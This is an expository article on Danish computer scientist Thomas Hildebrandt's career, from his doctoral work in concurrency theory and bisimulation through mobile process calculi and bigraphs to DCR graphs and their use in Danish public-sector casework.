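# The career and work of Thomas Hildebrandt, Danish computer scientist

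## Training in concurrency theory and first years at the IT University, 1995–2007

Thomas Troels Hildebrandt is a Danish computer scientist and professor at the University of Copenhagen's Department of Computer Science. He and his colleagues developed Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graphs, a rule-based language for describing work processes, and he now works on the digitalisation of law and casework and on the responsible use of AI. According to a speaker biography, *Thomas Hildebrandt*, this research grew out of formal semantics, the mathematics of what programs mean, and mathematical models of processes. He trained in both at Aarhus in the second half of the 1990s.

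### What concurrency theory studies

A concurrent system consists of several parts that run at the same time and interact with one another and with their surroundings. In his doctoral thesis, *Categorical Models for Concurrency*, Hildebrandt (2000) contrasted such systems with ordinary calculation. A program that calculates income tax takes figures in, gives a figure out and stops, and all that matters about it is the function from input to output. His example of a concurrent system is a nuclear power plant running in parallel with a safety monitor. That system may never finish, and its users care about which signals it accepts and sends as it runs, and what is still possible after each of them.

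Under Church's thesis, Turing machines, the lambda calculus and almost every modern programming language can compute exactly the same functions. Concurrency theory has no such common foundation, because researchers do not agree on what counts as observable behaviour. The field therefore accumulated competing models, languages and definitions of equivalence, and in much of his early work Hildebrandt tried to relate them to each other.

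Requirements on a system of this kind are usually safety or liveness properties. A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as a deadlock, in which no part of the system can move. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer. A finite run can show that a safety property is violated but can never refute a liveness property, since the answer might still come.

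To reason about all this, theorists use process calculi, small formal languages for concurrent systems. Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS) is one of the earliest. In it, *a.P* performs the action *a* and then behaves as *P*, while *P + Q* behaves as one or the other. Two drinks machines make a good test case:

- *coin.(tea + coffee)* takes a coin and then offers both drinks.
- *coin.tea + coin.coffee* settles which drink it will serve at the moment the coin goes in.

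Both machines allow the same sequences of actions, coin then tea and coin then coffee. But if the coffee outlet is jammed, the first machine still sells tea, while the second sometimes takes the coin and dispenses nothing. Comparing only their sequences of actions does not reveal this deadlock.

Bisimulation, a notion due to David Park, detects it. A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems that relates their starting states. If it relates *s* to *t*, then whenever *s* can perform an action, *t* must be able to perform the same action and reach a state related to the one *s* reaches, and vice versa.

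Suppose a bisimulation related the two machines. When the second takes a coin and moves to the state that offers only coffee, the first must also take a coin, and its only such step leads to the state that offers both tea and coffee. The bisimulation would then have to relate these two states, but it can't, because the first machine can now serve tea and the second can't. The proof requires switching which machine must match the other, because the first can copy anything the second does.

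Requiring instead that the two systems have identical trees of possible behaviour would be too strict, because it would separate *coin.tea* from *coin.tea + coin.(tea + tea)*, which no customer could tell apart. Bisimulation falls between these two extremes. It is also a congruence for CCS, meaning that one can swap equivalent parts inside a larger system without changing how the whole behaves. For systems with finitely many states, a computer can determine whether two of them are bisimilar.

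### The Aarhus thesis

According to *Curriculum Vitae for Thomas Troels Hildebrandt* (Hildebrandt, 2016), he held a doctoral scholarship from August 1995 to August 1999 at BRICS (Basic Research in Computer Science), a centre at Aarhus University. Glynn Winskel supervised him. From February to June 1998 he was in Edinburgh, where Gordon Plotkin and Samson Abramsky hosted him, and that September he visited Prakash Panangaden at McGill University in Montreal. His dissertation is dated 29 October 1999, and BRICS published it in February 2000.

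Winskel's signature idea, the event structure, matters for Hildebrandt's later work. Winskel's thesis, *Events in Computation* (1980), centres on event structures, which describe a system as a set of events with relations between them. The simpler variant described in the *event structure* entry of nLab, an online mathematics reference, has two relations. One event may depend on another, and two events may conflict, which means that they never occur in the same run. A configuration is a possible state of the system, represented by the set of events that have happened so far. It contains no conflicting events, and it includes every event that its members depend on.

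The first drinks machine has three events: coin, tea and coffee. Tea and coffee each depend on the coin and conflict with each other. Its configurations are the empty set, {coin}, {coin, tea} and {coin, coffee}. The second machine needs two distinct coin events, in conflict, each leading to its own drink. Two events are concurrent when they neither depend on each other nor conflict. *Event Structures* (Winskel, 1987) calls the resulting configurations, which contain neither event, either one alone, or both, a "little square". Winskel's general definition replaces fixed dependency with a looser relation of enabling, so it can also describe a light bulb wired to two parallel switches, where closing either one is enough. An event happens at most once, so a ticking clock needs infinitely many events. DCR graphs also describe a process by events and relations between them.

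The thesis's other main tool was category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the arrows between them. Here the objects are systems, and an arrow from one system to another shows how the second can imitate the steps of the first. Winskel and Mogens Nielsen had used such arrows to translate between rival models of concurrency. With André Joyal, they then found a general way to define bisimulation, based on a choice of what counts as a single observation, such as a finite sequence of actions. An arrow is "open" if, whenever an observation can be extended in the imitating system, the matching observation in the original can be extended too. Two systems are bisimilar if some third system has open arrows to both. Using finite sequences as observations gives Park's bisimulation, and other choices give other equivalences. Hildebrandt applied this approach to three topics.

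The first was independence. A plain transition system, a diagram of states and labelled steps, cannot distinguish two independent actions from a choice between doing *a* before *b* and *b* before *a*, but several richer models can. Hildebrandt and Vladimiro Sassone compared two of them, one that names events explicitly and one that derives them from information about which steps are independent. They identified exactly which systems of the first kind correspond to those of the second, which gave a translation in both directions.

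Hildebrandt and Sibylle Fröschle studied bisimulation for models of this type. History-preserving bisimulation requires matching runs to have the same pattern of causes. Its hereditary version, which the open-arrow recipe produces, adds backtracking, so that matching runs must still match after a corresponding step is undone in each, provided no later step depends on it. An algorithm can decide the plain version for finite systems. Fröschle and Hildebrandt hoped to help show that the hereditary version is decidable too, but Marcin Jurdziński and Nielsen proved that it is not. Fröschle and Hildebrandt did establish a hierarchy of equivalences between the two versions, in which backtracking is limited to a fixed number of steps. Each of these is decidable, but every increase in the limit can distinguish systems that the lower limit treats as equivalent. No fixed limit therefore gives the full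 hereditary version for all systems, though they found a restricted class for which one suffices. Hildebrandt credited the decidability result to Fröschle, adding that he had found the idea independently.

The second topic, fairness, is a form of liveness that excludes certain infinite runs, such as one in which a ready component waits forever. Milner had extended a synchronous relative of CCS with a "finite delay", which lets a process idle for any finite number of steps but not forever. Ordinary bisimulation cannot distinguish this from an unlimited delay, because after any finite number of idle steps both processes have the same options. Milner's remedy distinguished these two, but Peter Aczel had pointed out that it equated other processes that differ. In Aczel's example, one process can idle forever with an action *a* always available, while the other can idle forever only by losing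 the ability to do *a* at some point.

Hildebrandt used presheaves, which in this setting work like tables. For each sequence of actions, a presheaf lists the different ways a process can carry it out and records how longer runs extend shorter ones. He added infinite sequences to the table, so that an infinite run is allowed only if it has an entry, even when every finite piece of it is possible. The open-arrow recipe then yielded an equivalence that Matthew Hennessy and Colin Stirling had already defined by other means, and that does distinguish Aczel's pair. Hildebrandt used this model to give the first compositional semantics of Milner's calculus with finite delay that agrees, up to that equivalence, with Milner's step-by-step rules. In this semantics, the unlimited delay of a process *t* is the greatest solution of the equation *x = wait.x + t*, and the finite delay is the least.

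The third topic was dataflow, which concerns networks of boxes that pass values along buffered channels. Gilles Kahn had shown in the 1970s that if every box is deterministic, each can be treated as a function from input streams to output streams, and the behaviour of the whole network can be calculated from these functions. The obvious way to extend this to boxes that make choices is to replace functions with relations, but this can give wrong results when a network contains feedback, even if its boxes are deterministic. For example, suppose a box copies every incoming value to two outputs, one of which is connected back to its input. If the feedback channel starts empty, nothing ever comes out. The relational calculation requires only that the values around the loop agree, and since any sequence agrees with itself, it predicts that any sequence may come out.

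Hildebrandt, Panangaden and Winskel replaced relations with profunctors. A relation records whether an input and an output can go together, whereas a profunctor records the set of ways in which they can. This let them keep only the runs in which each value on a feedback wire appears as output before it is read as input, which removed the spurious predictions. They also proved that bisimulation in this model is a congruence for connecting boxes in series, in parallel and through feedback. The paper appeared at the CONCUR conference in 1998 and in a journal in 2004. The model covers only finite, partial runs. When Hildebrandt finished his thesis, he still hoped to combine it with the treatment of fairness, and he described the work on both topics as first steps.

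### Processes that move

In October 1999 Hildebrandt took a postdoctoral post at the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU) on embedded systems with limited resources. He became assistant professor there in October 2000 and associate professor in 2002. From 2000 to 2003 he headed the study programme in Internet and Software Technology.

His research moved towards devices and programs that change location. *A Calculus of Mobile Resources* (Godskesen, Hildebrandt and Sassone, 2002) presented a process calculus for mobile computing devices, such as smartcards, that can be nested but not copied. *Bisimulation Congruences for Homer* (Hildebrandt, Godskesen and Bundgaard, 2004) introduced its successor, a calculus of "Higher-Order Mobile Embedded Resources" that allowed copying. The acronym also alludes to the Trojan horse and the danger of letting in a resource with something hidden inside.

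Many earlier calculi let one process send another as inert code, which starts to run on arrival and cannot then move again. In Homer, *n[r]* stands for a process *r* running at location *n*. A matching "take" instruction removes *r* in the middle of its computation and puts it wherever the variable *x* occurs in the receiver. If *x* occurs twice, there are two running copies. Locations can be nested, and an address such as *server:80* reaches location 80 inside the server. Two neighbouring locations cannot exchange processes directly, so a process in the surrounding location has to fetch and forward them, as a router does.

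When a running process that uses a private channel name is copied in Homer, each copy gets its own name if the name is private to the inside of the location, and the copies share it if its scope already extends outside. Moving a part that mentions the name out of the location widens that scope. An outsider can therefore discover whether a part mentions the name by moving it out and then copying what remains. As a result, two processes can be equivalent only if they have the same free names, which are the names they use that are not private to them. The three authors added an operator that attaches an unused name to a process, so that sensible equations hold again.

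It was hard to prove that bisimilar Homer processes stay equivalent in every context. Hildebrandt and colleagues did so by extending Howe's method, a proof technique from functional programming. Their bisimulation was sound, meaning it related only processes that no context can distinguish, but they could not show that it related all such processes. Godskesen and Hildebrandt (2005) proved that a variant captures the equivalence exactly in the strong case, where internal steps count as well. The same three authors returned to the smartcard problem in *Typing Linear and Non-Linear Higher-Order Mobile Embedded Resources with Local Names* (2007). Their type system lets copyable and uncopyable resources coexist and guarantees that no computation duplicates the uncopyable ones.

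### Bigraphs

A larger project, built on Milner's theory of bigraphs, ran alongside Homer. A bigraph combines two structures over the same set of nodes. One nests the nodes to record where they are, and the other records how they are linked. Milner (2006), in *Pervasive Process Calculus*, stressed that the two are independent: "where you are does not affect whom you may talk to". His example is a building whose rooms contain computers. People with phones move between the rooms, and a conference call can link someone inside to someone far away. Rules rewrite the bigraph step by step. One rule lets a person enter a room and keeps all of that person's links intact. Another lets a computer log in a person, but only if both are in the same room.

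The Bigraphical Programming Languages project at ITU aimed to let engineers write programs for mobile systems in a language open to mathematical analysis, without having to know the underlying theory. According to Birkedal (2004), *Bigraphical Programming Languages*, the project began in January 2004 and had five researchers and three doctoral students. Milner, who worked with the group from Cambridge, named Lars Birkedal and Hildebrandt as its leaders.

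The group tried bigraphs on several problems. Birkedal, Søren Debois, Ebbe Elsborg, Hildebrandt and Henning Niss modelled a building whose sensors keep an up-to-date record of who is where. Their paper on this model was Hildebrandt's most cited by late 2016, with 109 citations on Google Scholar. *Bigraphical Semantics of Higher-Order Mobile Embedded Resources with Local Names*, by Bundgaard and Hildebrandt, expresses Homer in bigraphs. Because Homer mixes copying with private names, they had to redefine how bigraph rules handle their parameters. To run a bigraph, a computer must find the places where a rule applies. Birkedal, Bundgaard and colleagues noted in *Bigraphical Programming Languages for Pervasive Computing* that this is close to a graph problem with no known efficient general solution, but they hoped that the small size of typical rules would keep it manageable.

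The project produced theory and prototypes, but not the programming language it was named after. In a dissertation from the group, Elsborg gave only a "partial answer" to whether bigraphs suit this kind of computing. *The BPL Tool* (Højsgaard and Glenstrup, 2011) later described software for simulating and drawing bigraphs.

One line of research led Hildebrandt towards software for office work. XML, a common text format for structured data, nests elements inside elements much as bigraphs nest places. Hildebrandt, Niss and Martin Olsen used this similarity to represent part of WS-BPEL, an industry language for business processes. In the resulting prototype, Distributed Reactive XML, the description of a process, its current state and the rules of the language are all XML documents in a store shared between computers. Birkedal and colleagues considered it a proof of concept. They intended it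 for staff who share information and coordinate tasks from mobile devices, with electronic medical records as a topical example.

From 2004 to 2011 Hildebrandt also directed Foundations for Innovative Research-Based Software Technologies (FIRST), an international research school for doctoral students. All the computer science departments in eastern Denmark took part. The speaker biography dates his directorship from 2003 and his associate professorship from 2011, but Hildebrandt's CV is the safer source for these dates because it is earlier and more detailed. In October 2007 he organised a FIRST autumn school at ITU on the theory and practice of business process execution.

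## A rule-based language for work processes, 2007–2017

Hildebrandt led two research projects that applied concurrency theory to office and hospital work. Computer Supported Mobile Adaptive Business Processes (CosmoBiz) ran from 2007 to 2011, with Microsoft Development Center Copenhagen as its industrial partner and 5.2 million kroner in public funding. It continued the work on bigraphs and business processes. Trustworthy Pervasive Healthcare Services (TrustCare) received 8.4 million kroner. According to the IT University of Copenhagen's *Trustworthy Pervasive Healthcare Services*, it ran from January 2008 to June 2012 and aimed to provide IT support for treatment that involves many professions and organisations and has to change along the way. The Department of Computer Science at the University of Copenhagen (DIKU) and the Danish workflow company Resultmaker also took part.

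Resultmaker already sold a rule-based system to the Danish public sector. *A Formal Model For Declarative Workflows* (Mukkamala, 2012) describes the system's patented "Process Matrix", which let any activity happen any number of times unless a rule prevented it. One rule made activity A a "logical predecessor" of B, meaning A had to come before B, and B had to be repeated if A was. The product worked, but nobody had defined its rules mathematically. Raghava Rao Mukkamala set out to do this as Hildebrandt's doctoral student in TrustCare, and the work led to DCR graphs.

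### The trouble with flowcharts

The standard example came from a field study of paper-based cancer treatment at Danish hospitals. A doctor who prescribes medicine must afterwards sign the patient record, and must not sign an empty one. A simple two-step flowchart, prescribe and then sign, rules out writing two prescriptions before signing, or signing twice, although the rules allow both. A flowchart that allows everything the rules allow needs loops and an exit that can be reached only after a signature.

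If the process also includes a nurse, who must give the prescribed medicine but only after the doctor has signed, the flowchart's author has to rewrite both the loop and the test for leaving it. In a declarative model, which states the rules and allows any order of steps that satisfies them, the same change takes one new event and two new rules.

In *Safety, Liveness and Run-time Refinement for Modular Process-Aware Information Systems* (2015), Debois, Hildebrandt and Slaats also argued that when a law changes, it is hard to tell which boxes in a flowchart implemented the old version. A flowchart shows some rules at its decision points, but the rest are implicit in the order of its boxes. The problem is worse for long-running cases such as mortgages, because the change has to be applied to cases already under way.

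Wil van der Aalst and Maja Pesic had already proposed a declarative language, Declare, which draws rules as arrows between activities and translates them into linear-time temporal logic (LTL), a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". To run a process, software usually then compiles the logic into an automaton, whose states are hard to relate to the original arrows. Mukkamala also acknowledged that users of declarative models in general cannot simply follow a line to the next box, because a person or program must first work out which steps the rules permit. He and Hildebrandt therefore wanted a small, fixed set of rules and a state that could be drawn on the same diagram.

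### Events, relations and the marking

In *Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (2011), Hildebrandt and Mukkamala built on Winskel's event structures. They added obligations, let events repeat, and replaced permanent conflict with exclusions that a later event can reverse. They also assigned roles so that, for example, only someone acting as a doctor can sign.

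A DCR graph has a set of events, each labelled with an action, and four relations between them:

- **Condition**, *a →• b*. While *a* is included, *b* cannot happen until *a* has happened at least once.
- **Response**, *a •→ b*. Whenever *a* happens, *b* becomes pending, meaning that it must eventually happen or be excluded.
- **Exclude**, *a →% b*. When *a* happens, *b* drops out of the process.
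- **Include**, *a →+ b*. When *a* happens, *b* comes back in.

The state of the graph is its marking, a triple (*Ex, Re, In*) of sets: the events executed at least once, the pending responses and the events currently included. An event *e* may happen if it belongs to *In* and every included event that is a condition for it belongs to *Ex*. When *e* happens, the marking changes as follows:

- *Ex* gains *e*.
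- *Re* loses *e*, then gains every response to *e*.
- *In* gains the events that *e* includes and loses those that it excludes.

An event cannot both include and exclude the same event. An event can exclude itself, which limits it to one occurrence, and it can be a response to itself, which makes it pending again as soon as it has happened.

An excluded event cannot happen, no longer blocks the events it is a condition for, and creates no obligation even if it is pending. A finite run is therefore "accepting" if no event is both pending and included at the end (*Re ∩ In = ∅*). An infinite run is accepting if no event stays pending and included forever without happening.

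Ordinary event structures are a special case. Each event excludes itself, and conflicting events exclude each other.

### An illustration: one application, two endings

The following graph is an illustration, not a model from the literature. Its four events are *apply*, *hear* (the authority hears the applicant), *decide* and *withdraw*. Applying is a condition for hearing and for withdrawing, and hearing is a condition for deciding. Deciding is a response to applying, and withdrawing excludes deciding. At the start, all four events are included, and none is executed or pending.

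| Events so far | Executed | Pending | Included | Possible next | Acceptable end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | all four | apply | yes |
| apply | apply | decide | all four | apply, hear, withdraw | no |
| apply, hear | apply, hear | decide | all four | all four | no |
| apply, hear, decide | apply, hear, decide | none | all four | all four | yes |
| apply, withdraw | apply, withdraw | decide | apply, hear, withdraw | apply, hear, withdraw | yes |

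The run *apply, hear, decide* is acceptable because making the decision removes it from the pending set. In *apply, withdraw*, the decision is still pending, but it is no longer included, so the authority does not have to make it.

The graph also has two faults that are easy to miss. First, someone who applies again after withdrawing will never get a decision, because nothing includes *decide* again. An include relation from *apply* to *decide* fixes this. Second, after one hearing, the authority can decide every later application without a new one, since a condition requires only that an event has happened at least once. In Hildebrandt and Mukkamala's hospital example, a nurse can likewise go on giving medicine after a new, unsigned prescription. They defended this by arguing that the nurse may have to continue the previous treatment.

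Hildebrandt, Mukkamala and Slaats introduced a fifth relation, the milestone, in *Nested Dynamic Condition Response Graphs*. It handles cases where an event may have to happen more than once. If *a* is a milestone for *b*, then *b* cannot happen while *a* is included and pending. In the illustration, applying could make a hearing pending, with the hearing as a milestone for the decision. Every new application would then block the decision until the next hearing. Withdrawing would have to exclude the hearing as well, because a withdrawn case would otherwise still need one, and applying would have to include it again.

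The same paper introduced nesting, which groups events inside a larger one so that a single arrow can apply to all of them. Software can flatten a nested graph into an ordinary one, but the result has more arrows.

### Büchi automata

A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Standard verification tools work on these automata, so a faithful translation makes those tools available for DCR graphs.

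Several events can be pending at once, so if any one of them happening counted as progress, a process could fulfil the same obligation repeatedly and neglect another forever. To prevent this, Hildebrandt and Mukkamala put the events in a fixed order and added a pointer to each state. The automaton enters an accepting state when the obligation next in line is met or excluded, or when no included event is pending. A silent step, which can repeat forever, represents waiting and lets the automaton handle finite runs too. Their theorem is that every finite DCR graph has exactly the same runs and accepting runs as its automaton.

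Each event can be in or out of three sets, so each added event multiplies the number of conceivable markings by eight. The four-event illustration has 8⁴ = 4,096 conceivable markings, although only nine can arise. Mukkamala's dissertation describes a translation into the input language of SPIN, a program that searches such state spaces for violations of safety and liveness properties.

Debois and his co-authors also gave a translation in the other direction, representing each transition of a Büchi automaton by an event. When an event happens, it excludes the events for transitions leaving the old state and includes those for transitions leaving the new one. Two extra events are always pending and can never happen. Only one of them is included at a time, and they swap whenever the automaton leaves an accepting state. A run is acceptable only if the swaps go on forever, because otherwise one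 of the two events stays included as an unmet obligation.

They used a similar construction for finite runs to show that DCR graphs describe exactly the behaviour that finite-state machines can recognise, for finite and infinite sequences together. Hildebrandt, Mukkamala and Slaats had conjectured in 2011 that the graphs were as expressive as Büchi automata, and therefore more expressive than the logic behind Declare.

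### Sub-processes and their price

Some casework cannot be modelled with a fixed set of events. Exformatics, a Danish supplier of case-management software, built a system for a foundation that awards grants. Each application needs its own recommendation to the board, and nobody knows in advance how many applications will arrive. In *Hierarchical declarative modelling with refinement and sub-processes*, Debois, Hildebrandt and Slaats (2014) extended DCR graphs with sub-processes that are created while the process is running. A year later they worked out how much expressive power this adds.

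In their simplified version of the grant process, each application received creates a new pair of events, *approve* and *reject*. Approval starts as pending and is a condition for the board meeting, while rejection excludes approval. The board therefore cannot meet until the committee has approved or rejected every application.

The extended language is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation. The proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that is known to be as powerful as any other. Adding one to a counter creates a new copy of a "subtract" event, and each copy can be used once. The event for "this counter is zero" has all unused copies as conditions, so it can happen only when none are left. The resulting process has an acceptable run exactly when the machine halts.

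This power makes it harder to check changes to the rules of a running case. A change is a refinement if, considering only the old events, it allows no behaviour that the old rules forbade. In the extended language, no algorithm can decide for every change whether it is a refinement, and intuition is unreliable. Suppose the board may not meet during an open round until an application has arrived. Adding a rule that an audit excludes the receipt of applications would let the board meet after an audit without having received any, because an excluded event no longer counts as a condition. The rule therefore allows new behaviour, although it looks like a pure restriction. Blocking applications with a new condition instead avoids the problem.

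Debois and colleagues turned the lesson into a test that software can run. Broadly, new rules are safe if they neither include nor exclude events of the existing process and do not reuse its labels for new local events. The test rejects some harmless changes. *Replication, refinement & reachability* (2017) proves that, even without sub-processes, deciding whether a given event can ever happen is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Deciding refinement is also NP-hard.

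### Trials with Exformatics

The first test in a commercial project began with a small public grant to Exformatics and ITU. The customer was Landsorganisationen i Danmark (LO), then the umbrella organisation for most Danish trade unions, which needed a system for handling members' complaints jointly with its employer counterpart, Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening (DA). *Designing a Cross-organizational Case Management System using Dynamic Condition Response Graphs*, by Hildebrandt, Mukkamala and Slaats, reported on the project in 2011. The researchers acted as consultants and drew DCR graphs alongside the usual sequence diagrams and mock-ups in meetings with Exformatics and LO.

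The first graph had only four events: create a case, manage it, arrange a meeting and hold the meeting. Further meetings revealed a complication in how the parties agree on a date. LO proposes dates, DA accepts or proposes others, LO may do the same, and this can in principle go on forever. Nobody may hold the meeting while the negotiation is open. The researchers devised nesting and the milestone relation to express these rules. In one run, DA answers LO's proposal with dates of its own, which leaves both sides with a pending acceptance and blocks the meeting. When LO accepts, both acceptance events are excluded. DA's acceptance is still pending but no longer matters, and the meeting must now be held.

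Hildebrandt and colleagues concluded that the graphs suited this kind of requirement, whereas sequence diagrams mostly show sample runs. They also found that BPMN 2.0, the industry standard for process diagrams, is inconsistent about what an arrow means inside "ad-hoc" processes, its feature for loosely structured work. One passage seems to describe a response and another a condition. The study is a demonstration by the language's inventors, with no comparison group or measurements. Its most useful result was a list of what the language lacked, including support for time, data and exceptions, and a way to derive each organisation's local view from the common graph. Mukkamala's dissertation supplied a method for deriving these views by splitting a graph into smaller DCR graphs that communicate, with a proof that together they behave like the original.

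Two years later, Slaats, Mukkamala and colleagues described the tools in *Exformatics Declarative Case Management Workflows as DCR Graphs* (2013). Exformatics had built an editor in which users could draw a graph and click through it, and a process engine that ran graphs inside its case-management product. Previously, the product had organised tasks into phases that users changed by hand. The company now handled its own incoming invoices with a DCR graph. Once an invoice is entered, the responsible employee must approve it. The manager must also approve invoices of 1,000 euros or more, and the chief executive must also approve those above 20,000 euros. The approval phase is a milestone for payment, so if someone corrects the figures, the company cannot pay until everyone required has approved the invoice again.

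The authors said they had no quantitative evaluation of the tools' usefulness or commercial prospects, and that a lack of design and simulation tools had limited the use of DCR graphs in the LO project. New work was under way, including an invoice system for the Danish Cancer Society that would run on the process engine.

Their teaching trial gives a better idea of how people cope with the language. In the spring of 2012 and again in 2013, about 40 bachelor students at ITU modelled processes from their own field studies, first in BPMN and then as DCR graphs. When they turned to the rules, the groups realised that most of their BPMN diagrams described one fairly rigid path on which everything goes well. Most groups needed two attempts before they were modelling requirements rather than a procedure. The editor was available only in 2013. The teachers found that it made learning much easier,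 though some students still struggled to picture which paths a graph allowed. These are teachers' impressions of two different classes, so they cannot isolate the editor's effect.

Slaats and colleagues also cited a separate study of practitioners at a Dutch software company, some of whom saw Declare and others DCR graphs. The practitioners considered rules useful for the right kind of work, but the results pointed towards a hybrid of rules and flowcharts.

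### The Process and System Models group

Mukkamala came to the subject from a career in the IT industry. Hildebrandt had supervised his master's thesis in 2005 and introduced him to process calculi and bigraphs. Mukkamala's dissertation of February 2012 contains the formal core of DCR graphs, their first extensions, the method for distributing the graphs and prototype tools. He was still at ITU when the 2013 paper appeared.

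Tijs Slaats worked at Exformatics while he took an industrial doctorate at ITU. According to the university, the doctoral project ran from 2012 to 2014 and received just over a million kroner in public funding. He then became a postdoctoral researcher on Computational Artifacts (CompArt), a project with the University of Copenhagen about the tools people use to coordinate their work.

Søren Debois had written his doctorate in the bigraph project, supervised by Lars Birkedal and Hildebrandt. On his ITU page, Debois calls himself "a principal author" of the DCR notation and lists theoretical work on sub-processes, concurrency and expressive power. He also designed the DCR Workbench, a research tool, and contributed substantially to the core of the commercial process engine.

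From 2012 Hildebrandt headed ITU's Process and System Models group. In 2016 he listed DCR graphs and bigraphs among his main research areas, and he worked with group members on a program for checking bigraph models. Outside his work with Exformatics, he started a national interest group on processes and IT in 2010, which grew to more than 250 members, and from 2012 he also worked as an independent consultant on digitalisation. In 2015 he led a project with the railway operator DSB and the rail infrastructure manager Banedanmark to map emergency and security procedures in public transport and their dependence on IT.

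In a talk at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany that year, Hildebrandt presented DCRGraphs.net, a commercial tool that lets several people design and simulate a process together. He reported that Exformatics had applied DCR graphs to real cases in healthcare, finance and emergency management. He also noted that adding time to the language keeps its behaviour finite-state, whereas adding sub-processes does not.

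## Professor in Copenhagen and the rules put to use in Danish casework, 2017–2021

KMD, an IT company that the Danish public sector owned until 2009, bought the first licence to build DCR graphs into another firm's product. In 2014 it had acquired the software company Scanjour, whose case-management suite became KMD WorkZone. Customers included the tax authority, the armed forces and several universities.

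Nørgaard, Andreasen and colleagues (2017) reported in *Declarative Process Models in Government Centric Case and Document Management* that the laws governing state institutions changed substantially every six to twelve months. WorkZone had "phases", which were easy to set up but did little more than track milestones, and "workflows", which guided staff closely but were expensive to build and change. KMD wanted something in between that its customers' own experts could edit.

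KMD and Exformatics first met about the integration in early September 2016, and KMD showed a beta version on 1 November. The work went quickly because Exformatics' engine, rather than WorkZone, interprets the graph. The engine does this through four functions: start a graph, carry out an event, list the events that are possible or pending, and move the clock forward. After each event, WorkZone fetches a new list and shows it to the caseworker. Customers got the first full version in the summer of 2017. Early uses included contract management, map production, taxi drivers' licences and safety checks on electrical installations.

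Nørgaard and colleagues reported that users could amend the models after fewer than ten hours of instruction. They also noticed that customers tended to draw "somewhat linear models", which suggests that a rule-based notation does not by itself stop people from thinking in flowcharts. Nørgaard's team worked for KMD, Exformatics and ITU, and wrote the paper before they had results from the rollout. It provides good evidence that the integration was easy, but little about whether casework improved.

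Two figures for the technology's reach count all WorkZone users, whether or not they ever open a DCR graph. Nørgaard and colleagues reported about 40,000 seats, while the IT University of Copenhagen reported more than 60,000 state employees. López, Debois and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Business Process Compliance using Reference Models of Law* that DCR technology supports 70% of central government institutions. Scanjour had won the same share of the state market, so this figure probably describes WorkZone too.

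### EcoKnow and the move to DIKU

In June 2017 Hildebrandt said that once an IT system stops prescribing fixed routes, researchers can collect data on what workers do when they decide for themselves. That October, Innovation Fund Denmark provided 16 million kroner of the 25 million kroner budget for EcoKnow, a project with Hildebrandt as principal investigator. The project focused on services for unemployed people and for young people with special needs.

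The partners were ITU, the University of Copenhagen, the Technical University of Denmark, Exformatics, KMD, the municipalities of Syddjurs and Copenhagen, the Danish social workers' association, the law firm Kammeradvokaten, the company Globeteam and the Italian firm MAPS. Infoventure and Fujitsu joined later.

The original plan was to turn legislation into rules that lawyers and caseworkers could maintain themselves, and to find patterns in thousands of earlier cases and use them to recommend a course of action. The IT University of Copenhagen compared this to a GPS calculating a new route, since the recommendation would be updated when a client fell ill or the law changed. The partners would test the technology in Exformatics' tools and in Momentum, KMD's system for job centres, and in the last phase would look at other countries and at finance and healthcare. Hildebrandt expected municipalities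 to be able to halve their budgets for developing and maintaining case-management systems.

In 2018 he left ITU for a professorship at DIKU, though EcoKnow remained based at ITU. He founded the Software, Data, People and Society section there and became its head. He belongs to the department's process modelling group with Tijs Slaats and Boris Düdder. The University of Copenhagen's *Process Modelling and Intelligence* describes a group with backgrounds ranging from process algebra and category theory to data science. Besides EcoKnow, it lists a publicly funded project on hybrid process management.

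During EcoKnow, one of the partners founded DCR Solutions to keep the tools in use after the project ended. The company replaced Exformatics in the partnership. Hildebrandt sat on its board from 2018 to 2021, including when he promoted the technology in the press in 2019.

### The case against flowcharts

Two notorious public systems formed the background to that campaign. Amanda, which cost billions of kroner, was supposed to record data about unemployed people, but it was unstable and slower than the procedures it replaced. EFI was supposed to automate the collection of tax debts, but by 2019 it was on hold.

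Hildebrandt put much of the blame for such failures on how projects begin. Consultants analyse an organisation's work and draw an idealised flowchart, often without involving the staff who do it, and programmers then build what the chart shows. In the University of Copenhagen's *New technology to prevent future IT flops in the public sector*, he called this a "factory-like mindset" that suits only highly predictable processes. In Aktuel Naturvidenskab's *En verden uden Amanda* ("A world without Amanda"), he added that conditions change before these projects go live. By then the organisation has often dismissed the staff who knew the work, leaving nobody to fill the gaps or maintain the digital version.

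He started from the rules instead. The software gives caseworkers a checklist of what they must do before closing a case and lets them choose the order. By then Syddjurs and other municipalities were using the technology, and the consultancies Deloitte and Implement had begun to certify their staff in it.

The argument is plausible for casework, but Hildebrandt offered no analysis of Amanda or EFI to show that flowcharts made them fail. He also named causes unrelated to notation, such as excessive size, too little testing and the exclusion of expert users, all of which could affect a rule-based project too. The university wrote that the technology could save society billions of kroner, but gave no calculation. Hildebrandt would not promise an end to failed projects, and said only that much would be gained by reversing "50 years" of blind focus on flowcharts.

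### What caseworkers do with rules

Fieldwork within EcoKnow provides a better test of the argument. In *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt (2020) studied child protection in one Danish municipality for four weeks between autumn 2017 and spring 2018. They report full-day observations of five social workers, ten meetings, about 50 documents, and 21 interviews with 13 people, including lawyers and IT staff.

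A case is supposed to go through seven stages, from examining the child to following up on an action plan, but the social workers moved back and forth between them, and any stage could recur. This supports Hildebrandt's objection to fixed sequences.

Some steps, however, had to be taken in a set order. A social worker, called Anna in the study, recommended taking three siblings into care without their parents' consent. The municipal committee for children and young persons refused. Anna and her managers then brought in the national Social Appeals Board, which also found that the conditions for compulsory removal were not met, but was worried enough to want the parents' abilities investigated. The investigation concluded that the children could not live at home. Anna still had to go back to the committee, which this time agreed. Rule-based software can handle such cases, because a DCR graph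 can express the requirements as conditions, but it can leave the order of steps to staff only where the law does.

The harder part of Anna's work was deciding whether the children faced an "apparent risk", and people who read the same information disagreed about it. A checklist can prompt her to make the assessment, but she still has to make it herself. The law also requires an examination to cover family, school, health and several other named areas, plus "any other matters of relevance", and someone has to decide what those are. Freedom to choose the order of steps is a small part of what social workers mean by discretion.

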